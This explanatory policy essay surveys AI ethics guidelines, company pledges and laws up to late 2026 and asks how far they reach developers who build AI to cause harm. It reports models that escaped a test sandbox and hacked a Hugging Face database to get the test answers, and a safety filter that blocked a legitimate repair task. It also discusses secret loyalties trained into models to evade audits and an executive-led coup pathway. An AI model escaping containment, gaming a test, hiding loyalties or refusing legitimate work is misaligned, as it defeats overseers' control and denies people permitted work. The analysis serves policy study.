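# Rules for AI development and the risk from malicious developers

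## The question and its terms

AI development means designing, training and altering artificial intelligence systems, as opposed to using finished ones. Governments, companies, professional bodies and researchers have published many texts on how it should be done, from short statements of principle to statutes with fines. Whether these texts govern AI development in practice is a separate question from what they can do about people who build AI to cause harm.

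Existing rules govern AI development only in part. Guidelines have existed for years, but nobody faces a legal penalty for ignoring them. Legislators passed most of the binding rules in the mid-2020s and aimed them mainly at large companies whose activity is easy to see. Both the guidelines and the binding rules mainly address developers who might be careless, hurried or unfair but would read the text, rather than people who intend harm. How well a rule constrains a malicious developer therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can find out what that developer is doing.

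### One duty in four forms

A guideline is a published statement of how people should develop AI, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a named company or state to follow stated practices, and it also has no legal force. A binding rule is a law, regulation or treaty duty whose breach has legal consequences. Detection means finding out that a project exists or that someone has broken a rule, while verification means procedures that give one party justified confidence that another is keeping to a rule. Either can happen without the other. A journalist with a leaked memo may detect a breach without any verification procedure, and an inspector may verify everything at a declared site without detecting an undeclared one elsewhere.

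The duty to report a large training run shows how much a rule's form matters. Training a model means using large amounts of data to adjust its internal numbers, or parameters. This takes processing power, or compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The wordings below are invented for illustration.

Written as a principle, the duty might be "Developers should be open about large training runs." This binds no particular developer and gives nobody the job of looking for breaches. It also doesn't define "large", so a critic could hardly prove a breach. A developer who keeps quiet would suffer some embarrassment at worst.

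Now suppose that a company pledges to tell the government before it trains any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The pledge binds only that company. An employee, a journalist, or an official who was expecting notice might spot a breach, because they can compare what the company did with a definite promise. The consequence of a breach is bad publicity and lost goodwill. The company can also withdraw the pledge.

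A statute could require anyone who trains a model above the same line to notify a regulator within thirty days. It would bind every developer in the country who crosses the line, including those who never promised anything, and a breach could lead to a fine or prosecution. But the regulator will normally learn of a run from the notification itself. If the developer stays silent, the run may go unnoticed unless an employee talks or the regulator has powers to search. RAND, an American research organisation, studied how regulators enforce security standards in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors, and identified four elements as critical: leadership and institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement. A reporting law backed only by a fine has requirements and enforcement, but it lacks the staff, money and access needed for capacity and verification.

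In a treaty with inspections, each member state would declare every training run above the threshold on its territory and admit inspectors to its data centres. The treaty would bind only member states, which must then regulate their own companies. Inspectors can compare the declarations with the machines on site, and other states can monitor compliance with their own satellites and signals intelligence (national technical means). A breach may lead to a formal complaint, sanctions or the collapse of the treaty.

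A malicious developer would ignore the principle and never make the pledge. The law does bind such a developer, but it relies on them to report themselves. Of the four, only inspection offers a built-in chance of discovery without the developer's help, and only if the run exceeds a compute threshold and takes place where inspectors or satellites look. Someone who alters an existing model may need far less compute than any such threshold.

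### Builders, users and the careless

A malicious developer is a person, group or state that builds or modifies an AI system in order to cause harm. A malicious user causes harm with a system that others built, without altering the model. A careless developer does not intend harm but causes or risks it through bad design or weak control.

These distinctions come partly from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) classifies AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and why (on purpose, by mistake, through their environment, or independently, by changing themselves). The two stages and four causes give eight pathways. Deliberate harm before deployment is the malicious developer's pathway, and Yampolskiy includes in it sabotage by anyone with access to the project, even a janitor. Mistakes before deployment are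 the careless developer's pathway. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks, took this scheme as the starting point for its own classification of causes. Its example of deliberate harm after deployment is a person using a language model to produce fake news for political gain.

A study of rules, however, needs a slightly different dividing line from deployment, because it has to consider who can stop the harm. Yampolskiy puts a hacker who rewrites a released system in the same class as a user who gives it bad orders. The user usually works through a company's service, and the company can refuse the request or close the account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so someone can retrain it for harm without going through a company's service. That person is doing development, even if the model has already been released.

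A developer can do serious damage through carelessness alone, so an attack on a real target is not by itself evidence of malice. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models without their usual guardrails when the models escaped from their isolated environment. They broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, OpenAI researchers later disclosed that models had been misbehaving on OpenAI's servers for two months beforehand. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive dismissed any suggestion that OpenAI had acted maliciously.

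Yampolskiy nevertheless ranks deliberate malice as the most dangerous pathway and the hardest to defend against, because a purposeful designer can include every other kind of unsafe feature. His argument concerns how bad the outcome could be, and he does not estimate how often anyone will try. He adds that very little can be done until the law makes it a crime to create malevolent AI on purpose, which would require someone to decide what separates malevolent AI from a more effective weapon.

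Policy writing soon took up malice, but mostly without distinguishing developers from users. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) summarised a 2017 workshop in Oxford and the research that followed. It defined malicious use loosely, as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and covered cases in which someone deploys AI or compromises an AI system. Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected AI to make attacks on computers, people, property and political life cheaper, so that more people could carry them out. They made four recommendations: that policymakers work with technical researchers, that researchers take the harmful uses of their work seriously, that the field borrow good practice from areas such as computer security, and that everyone bring more kinds of expert into the discussion. All four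 are guidelines in the sense above, and legislation appeared only among the subjects for further research.

### Who might build AI to do harm

Malicious developers fall roughly into criminal groups, ideological or apocalyptic groups, states, and insiders or leaders of legitimate projects. Some of these differ in money and skill. The framework in RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has five levels of attacker capacity. The original version covered the theft of models, and its levels ranged from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced states, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Access and motive also matter. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) compares attackers on these as well as on money and skill, but it considers only those who would secretly tamper with one of the most advanced models, not malicious developers in general.

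They leave criminal groups off their main list, reasoning that tampering with a model pays poorly compared with ransomware, data theft or stealing the model outright, and takes more skill. That seems right for tampering, but the reasoning does not apply to a group that alters an open-weight model for its own use, which costs less and brings a more direct return.

Terrorist organisations have tight budgets and minimal to moderate skills, so Banerjee and Aarne expect their attempts to be crude, moderately likely to occur, and less likely to succeed than a state's. They also note that better AI tools could make such groups more capable. Fear of retaliation or prison restrains many of these groups, but it would presumably do less to restrain an apocalyptic sect that does not plan to survive.

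States have the money, the trained teams and a stock of undisclosed software flaws, and Banerjee and Aarne judge them the most likely attackers. The diplomatic damage from getting caught holds them back. A state also writes its own laws, so a programme that its neighbours regard as malicious may be lawful at home.

Insiders rely on access rather than money. They know the systems and the gaps in the monitoring, though prosecution is a deterrent and Banerjee and Aarne rate the threat as moderate. Staff who test models often work with versions that lack the public guardrails, and Transformer describes the worry that one of them might pass a model to a foreign government or use it for an attack. Executives face weaker checks than their employees. They can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's emissions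 fraud as precedents for misconduct by unaccountable leaders, though these are analogies from outside AI.

The most developed argument about leaders concerns secret loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how one might spread. If AI systems did most of the research at an AI company, the chief executive would no longer need the engineers' cooperation and could direct the systems to make the next generation loyal to him. Each loyal generation would then help build the next, until a government or an army deployed one. Outside auditors might well miss the loyalty, since their own AI would probably be weaker and they might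 not see the training data or the model's internals.

The argument needs AI far more capable than that of 2025, when Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing. They acknowledge that detection may improve too, and make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* has since reported that researchers can already train open-weight models to have proof-of-concept loyalties that evade black-box auditing, which means testing a model only through its inputs and outputs. This shows that a loyalty can escape one kind of test, but not that an executive could hide the work from colleagues.

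If it did happen, the duty to report a large training run would help little. The company would hide only the run's purpose. It would report the run on time and with the correct figure, and an inspector would find exactly the machines it had declared.

### The argument of 2016

Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, set out to describe how someone might create a malevolent AI, which to their knowledge nobody had done in print. They left out design details that could help an attacker. The paper offers no data, neither recorded attempts to build such a system nor an estimate of how many people would try, so its claims are best read as testable hypotheses.

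Pistono and Yampolskiy list eleven possible perpetrators: militaries, governments, corporations, villains bent on world domination, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people seeking death, psychopaths seeking fame, criminals, people who deny that AI is risky, and unethical AI safety researchers who want to justify their funding. Yampolskiy's popular version, *Fighting malevolent AI* in The Conversation, leaves out the villains and the depressed people. Most of the rest fit the four types above, but the psychopaths are lone individuals with few resources, unless they get them from someone else's model. The risk deniers do not belong on the list, because Pistono and Yampolskiy describe them as merely ignoring caution, which makes them careless developers. The list gives motives but doesn't show who is capable of acting on them, and only recorded cases can show which of these people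 have tried and how far they got.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's central claim is that a group with malevolent aims gains if no global board of experts oversees AI research. The board they imagine would examine each research proposal and decide whether it might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system able to solve problems in any domain. They argue that this would at least slow dangerous work. Public confusion about the risks could delay the board's creation. Even if the major powers signed a treaty, the group might need only one small state outside it to host its project.

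Even if a board slows dangerous work, it does not follow that a malevolent project gains without one. A board that examines proposals slows the people who submit them, and someone who means harm will not submit one. A malevolent project therefore gains from having no board only if the board, or somebody working with it, could have found undeclared projects. Press coverage in SiliconANGLE (2016) also presented resistance to oversight as a warning sign, but it is a poor one, because plenty of ordinary companies resist oversight to save money or protect trade secrets.

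Pistono and Yampolskiy's other main claim is that a group working with proprietary software and hardware could operate almost unobserved, using intellectual property law, trade secrecy or national security as its excuse. This is plausible for the code. Whether it holds for a whole project is an empirical question, since a large project also needs chips, electricity, buildings and staff, which secrecy about source code does not hide.

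Pistono and Yampolskiy concede that openness also carries a risk. If anyone can obtain the code of a safe system, people who could never have built one may be able to convert it into a malevolent one, and they say it is unclear how to prevent this. They still lean towards openness because more people have historically worked to repair software than to break it, though they grant that terrorists and criminals often find new weaknesses despite great defensive efforts. Open-weight models have since made the risk more pressing. Understanding AI warned in 2026 that someone might soon release a powerful open-weight model whose guardrails others could easily remove. But such models can also help defenders. Mint notes that after the Hugging Face break-in, the company's security team turned to an open-weight Chinese model for help with the repair because a leading American model's safety filters had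 blocked the task.

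## Reviews of the guidelines published before 2025

Brundage, Avin and colleagues published their four recommendations in 2018, when many organisations were writing AI guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of principles and guidelines from companies, governments, universities and charities, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Other researchers reviewed their own collections. All of these researchers read documents rather than observing developers at work. Their reviews are therefore good evidence of which organisations made statements about AI development and what they said, but cannot show whether the guidelines changed anyone's behaviour.

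### What the reviewers counted

Because there was no central database of AI guidelines, Jobin and colleagues began with four web pages that listed them, ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed up the references in the documents they found, adding new texts until 23 April 2019. They then tagged the relevant passages and sorted the tags into eleven ethical principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm; 60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

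The documents converge mostly in vocabulary. Jobin and colleagues found that they differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. Under transparency, for example, some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, while others were concerned with the data or the fact that a system used AI. Few documents defined responsibility, and those that named a responsible party chose developers, designers, institutions or the industry. It was also unclear who should enforce the principles.

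Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, repeated the study for the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, with 116 documents, and found growing agreement on the same five principles. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because two of the three original researchers did the work and sorted the new documents into categories from the old study. They supplemented their own reading with software that marked a document as covering a theme if it contained a single matching expression, so a passing mention counted as much as a detailed duty.

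Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared a smaller sample of documents that he judged relevant to the international debate, 21 in the preprint and 22 in the published version. He counted an issue only if a document discussed it in at least a paragraph, unless the whole document was a short list. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21. Hagendorff noticed that the most common issues were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. He is better known for asking whether guidelines affect decisions in AI and answering "No, most often not". He based that answer on an experiment with one professional code and on his reading of the pressures in the industry, since comparing the texts could not show whether they affected decisions.

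*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these reviews, covering 200 documents from 37 countries. The team merged two existing lists, removed the duplicates and searched the web for more documents. Team members each read a share of the documents, and one of them then reread the whole sample so that one person had applied the same criteria to every document. They identified 17 groups of principles, and the most common were much the same as in the earlier reviews.

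Corrêa and colleagues also recorded whether each document proposed soft law, meaning guidance without legal obligation, or legally binding regulation. Soft law appeared in 98% of documents and binding regulation in 4.5%, with some documents proposing both. Even among documents from governments, which alone can make law, the share proposing binding regulation was only 18.7%. These figures count proposals, so the 4.5% includes government papers that call for a law but are not themselves legally binding.

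Another doubtful figure is the share of documents that offered practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a program that reduces bias in a model. The published article puts it at 2%, but Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2022) had reported 27% in a preprint a year earlier, also called *Worldwide AI Ethics*. The neighbouring percentages are the same in both versions, so one of these figures may well be a misprint. Hagendorff looked for something narrower and found technical explanations in only two of the 21 guidelines he reviewed. Even if 27% is right, nearly three quarters of the documents set out values for developers without offering practical tools for applying them.

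All these counts give every document equal weight, though in Hagendorff's sample Microsoft's principles run to 75 words and a report by the IEEE, an engineers' association, runs to more than 108,000. The samples also lean towards rich, English-speaking countries. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country had issued one. Corrêa and colleagues collected more than twice as many documents, including 58 from the United States but only 11 from China, one from India and one from Africa. They attribute this partly to the languages they could read.

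### Recommendations and commitments

Corrêa and colleagues merged two lists, one of which was the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, compiled by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin. AlgorithmWatch labels each entry as a recommendation, a voluntary commitment or a "binding agreement". The first two labels correspond roughly to guidelines and voluntary commitments as defined above. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* counts as a recommendation because it advises other people, while OpenAI's charter counts as a voluntary commitment because it sets out the company's own aims.

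The difference between a recommendation and a voluntary commitment is sometimes small. AlgorithmWatch labels the 2019 principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, as a recommendation. It labels the principles that the G20 governments endorsed a month later as a voluntary commitment, although the G20 drew them from the OECD's.

AlgorithmWatch gives the total as 167, but the list has 157 entries, including a few duplicates. Of these, 108 are recommendations, 41 are voluntary commitments and eight are binding agreements. The last label covers much more than binding rules. It includes Canada's 2019 directive on automated decision-making, which federal departments have to follow, but also the Spanish telephone company Telefónica's principles for itself and an external advisory council that Google disbanded in 2019, less than two weeks after announcing it.

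Commitments are more credible when someone checks them, but reviews found that few guidelines provided for oversight or enforcement. Early in the project, AlgorithmWatch's *Ethical AI guidelines* examined 21 voluntary commitments, quality seals and similar schemes, and found that three mentioned some form of oversight or quality control. In April 2020, *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reported that only a fraction of more than 160 guidelines had the necessary enforcement mechanisms. *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI*, from CEPIS, a federation of European computing societies, puts the number at ten. AlgorithmWatch fairly cautioned that the other issuers might have arrangements they had not made public, but outsiders can hardly hold a company to a procedure they don't know about.

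AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020 and stopped taking submissions in April 2024, after efforts to share the work with volunteers had failed. None of the reviews covers the company pledges of 2023 and 2024.

### What the guidelines said about deliberate harm

Jobin and colleagues found a duty not to cause harm in 60 of the 84 documents they studied. The issuers were mostly concerned with discrimination, loss of privacy and physical injury rather than with malicious developers, though the duty could be read to cover them. Jobin and colleagues cite six documents that mention intentional misuse through cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, including the Asilomar principles and a report on machine learning by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences.

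Six documents would be one in ten of those on non-maleficence, but six is a minimum, because *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was in the sample and is not among them, although misuse is its whole subject. Jobin and colleagues cite it for "dual use", the problem that the same technology can serve peaceful and harmful ends. Their study therefore does not establish how often the guidelines dealt with deliberate harm, though it indicates that issuers seldom meant deliberate harm when they wrote about harm.

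Hagendorff's table shows a similar pattern. Seven of the 21 guidelines he reviewed discussed dual use, military AI or an arms race, which he treated as one issue. Hardly any discussed political abuse, such as automated propaganda, deepfakes and election fraud. He also states that none discussed a malevolent artificial general intelligence or threats to human existence. This is a slight overstatement, because the Asilomar principles, which were in his sample, include a single sentence calling for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks".

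Only two of the 21 guidelines dealt with protecting whistleblowers. This gap is serious because staff are the people most likely to notice if an executive secretly directs a project towards harm, and a guideline that encourages them to speak up is one of the few that could expose the project.

Jobin and colleagues found that 24 documents were intended for the issuer's own members or employees, 27 for a mixture of groups, and three specifically for developers or designers. All of these readers might want advice. Malicious developers, where they come up at all, are generally treated as third parties against whom the reader should take precautions, as in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

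Some guidelines are worded so that a malicious developer could comply with them. Corrêa and colleagues quote an IBM guide under which designers should align AI with the "norms and values of your user group". A criminal gang that built a model for its own members could follow this fully. IBM assumed that users are decent people, as an ordinary product team reasonably might, and obviously did not intend such a use.

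The nearest thing to a rule for developers who intend harm is in the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society of computer scientists. Where harm is an intentional part of a system, the code requires those responsible to ensure that the harm is ethically justified and to minimise it. This rule is presumably meant for engineers of weapons or police equipment. Having to examine their reasons can influence people who have doubts, but it will hardly stop someone who already means to do wrong.

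### From professional codes to company pledges

The ACM has had a code of conduct for decades and adopted the current one in 2018. Under it, all members agree to avoid harm and to take particular care over the risks of machine learning systems. Members who break it can lose their membership, but not their right to work. Experiments are needed to show whether the code changes members' decisions.

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a January 2017 conference in California held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Thousands of researchers and others signed the 23 principles. The signatories endorsed cooperation between developers to avoid cutting corners on safety, and agreed that those who build advanced AI share moral responsibility for its misuse.

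In May 2019 the members of the OECD and several other countries adopted a non-binding recommendation with five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy (OECD 2019). The principles call on developers to make systems that remain safe under foreseeable misuse by others as well as normal use.

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a much longer recommendation. UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) describes it as a "standard-setting instrument", but UNESCO recommendations do not bind states as treaties do. The governments agreed to promote assessments of AI's effects on human rights, and declared that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance.

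After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, attention moved to the companies that train the most capable models. At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) against intruders and insiders. Eight more companies made the same promises in September.

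In October 2023, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It lists eleven actions, including assessing risks before release and watching for patterns of misuse afterwards. The governments invited companies to adopt it and set no penalty for declining.

Two days later, at a summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They included the United States and China, which was unusual for a text on this subject. They agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and resolved to work together to identify the risks, but did not promise any particular restriction.

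At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds above which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

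The later pledges are more specific than the earlier principles, so breaches are easier to spot. Deliberate harm also became an explicit concern, mostly from attackers who steal a model, insiders who leak it and customers who misuse it. But only companies prominent enough to be invited signed the pledges.

### Laws that already applied

The reviews were not designed to find laws, so they cannot show whether AI development was unregulated before the EU AI Act of 2024. Ienca and Vayena excluded legislation from their sample. Searches for "ethical AI" or "AI principles" will not bring up a hacking statute or an export regulation, however much it restricts a developer. Corrêa and colleagues cite figures from the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University, in which the number of AI-related bills, described in their preprint as having passed into law, rose from one in 2016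 to 18 in 2021.

Data protection law applied to developers who used personal data to train a model, whatever the model was for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and it covers many organisations outside the Union that offer services to people inside it. *Ethics in AI* records that Brazil's equivalent came into force in September 2020. In spring 2023 the Italian regulator used the GDPR to stop ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about a month until it had made changes. This worked because OpenAI was a known company with customers to lose. The regulator could have done little about a group that secretly trained a model on stolen data.

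Among older laws, computer-crime law came closest to covering malicious developers, because liability depends on purpose. The United States has punished unauthorised access to computers under a federal statute since the 1980s. The Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime also asks states to criminalise the production of programs designed mainly for breaking into or damaging computers, where the maker intends such a use, although states may opt out of much of this. In Britain it has been an offence since 2008 to make a program or electronic data intending that someone use it to commit a computer crime. A person who retrains an open-weight model for hacking could commit this offence before attacking anyone.

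For this one kind of harm, some countries already had an offence similar to the one Yampolskiy called for in 2015. That offence doesn't cover propaganda or weapons design, and prosecutors have to prove intent, which may be hard when the same model can also be used to test a company's defences. Most importantly, the police first have to find the developer.

Export controls differ in that the duty falls on the seller. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls also apply to foreign manufacturers that use American technology. A developer cannot escape them by keeping quiet, as it can with a duty to report. But they depend on the buyer's location rather than its plans, so a malicious developer in a permitted country could buy the same chips as everyone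 else. They also don't affect chips that a developer already has.

China had binding rules on AI itself earlier than most countries. From March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion had to file details with the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic media took effect in January 2023, and interim measures for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, took effect in August 2023. The measures required providers to use lawful training data, keep prohibited content out of the results and pass a security assessment if their service could influence public opinion. They apply to services for the public in China and exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public.

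The United States briefly had a reporting rule like the hypothetical law described earlier. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies training or planning to train the most powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because of concern that they could assist work on dangerous pathogens. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the weights, how they protected them, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

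This reporting duty was closer to a check on hidden projects than anything in the guidelines, and the second threshold could have caught a fairly small project. It still relied on developers to report themselves. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not completed it when the administration changed. Because the duty rested on an executive order, a new president could end it without a vote in Congress. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

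## Which rules bind in late 2026 and whom they miss

President Trump revoked the reporting order in January 2025, which ended American companies' general duty to tell the federal government about large training runs. Congress had not replaced the order by December 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, still faced binding rules in the European Union, California, South Korea and China, and New York and Illinois had passed laws due to take effect in 2027. Most of these rules apply to companies that put a large model on the market or offer a service to the public, and they rely on those companies to identify themselves.

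### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so the European Commission, which enforces the chapter, published guidelines in July 2025. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission looks for models that were trained with at least 10²³ operations, can generate language, images or video, and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The compute figure is only an indicator, so a smaller model can qualify if it is general enough, and a larger one may fall outside the chapter if it does a single job such as modelling the weather.

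The provider of such a model, usually the company that puts it on the market, must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider writes the technical documentation itself, including the required statement of the tasks it intends the model to perform.

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models of their time. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 51 (DATUREX, *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*), the Commission can also designate a model of equivalent capability or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model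 crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) lists the other duties: providers must try to make the model misbehave in documented tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its hardware from intruders, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and Constantin notes that EU legislators left them unchanged when they simplified other parts of the Act in summer 2026. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

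Providers may also sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the Act still binds Meta, whereas companies could avoid the pledges of 2023 and 2024 by declining them. Because officials can evaluate a model, they can also check the provider's claims about it. But they must first learn that the model exists, usually from its release or from the provider's notice.

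### California, New York and Illinois

California and New York were the first American states to pass transparency and accountability rules for developers of frontier models, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. SB 53 is built around reporting and disclosure rather than prohibition, as Master of Something's online guide to American AI law, *The AI Regulation Map*, notes.

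A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, catastrophe means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger, and must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must publish a report with each new model and may not retaliate against staff who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. Few of the earlier guidelines protected whistleblowers.

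The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with a huge model but little revenue still has publication duties, but it cannot be fined under this clause for violating them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a news site on payments and technology, it applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports for their models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also register themselves through a state portal by the day the law takes effect, which will give New York an official list of frontier developers. The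 state may take action against a company that fails to register, but a spokesperson would not explain how.

Illinois followed in mid-2026 with SB 315. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the other two laws, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent firm, which begins in 2028 according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor can compare a company's published framework with what its staff do. In New York, a new centre at Binghamton University will instead evaluate advanced systems and help the state review the frameworks. Tam adds that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

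*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among the states on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. KPMG suggests that the state laws could become a national standard in practice, but warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of them under an executive order on state AI laws.

### South Korea and China

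South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers a wider range of companies than the American laws. Businesses of any size that offer generative AI must tell users so and label its output, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. If a system exceeds the government's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations and meets other conditions, its developer must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine is negligible for a frontier developer, so the ministry's power to order corrections probably matters more.

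China regulates AI without relying on a compute threshold. Its 2023 interim measures for generative AI services still apply, and regulators can order a provider that breaks them to correct the fault or suspend the service. Since September 2025, providers have also had to mark AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. An amendment that took effect in January 2026 added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but mostly in general terms, calling for ethical norms and better risk monitoring.

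One Chinese rule applies earlier in a project's life. Under trial measures on research ethics that took effect in December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies must put some sensitive projects before an ethics committee. A second group of experts must review some kinds of AI research, including algorithms able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems in settings that affect safety or health. This resembles a national version of the board that Pistono and Yampolskiy imagined in 2016, and it has the same limitation, which is that someone has to submit the project.

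### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It would oblige governments to keep activities in the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, must ratify the convention before it enters into force (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories. Only the Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention cannot enter into force until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot have been in force in December 2026 even if four more governments ratified the day after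 the list appeared.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio, reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before its institutions have started work. Jimoh still thinks the signatures matter, because the law of treaties already bars signatories from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Even in force, the convention would do little about military projects, because it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It also lets each party decide how to deal with private companies. The EU has declared that it will do this through the AI Act, so the convention adds no new duties for developers there.

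### What is still voluntary

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a document that the press refers to by two names. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that it is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but that Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

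Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. The company will monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator will each check that this monitoring works, and both will report to an independent committee of the board. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later.

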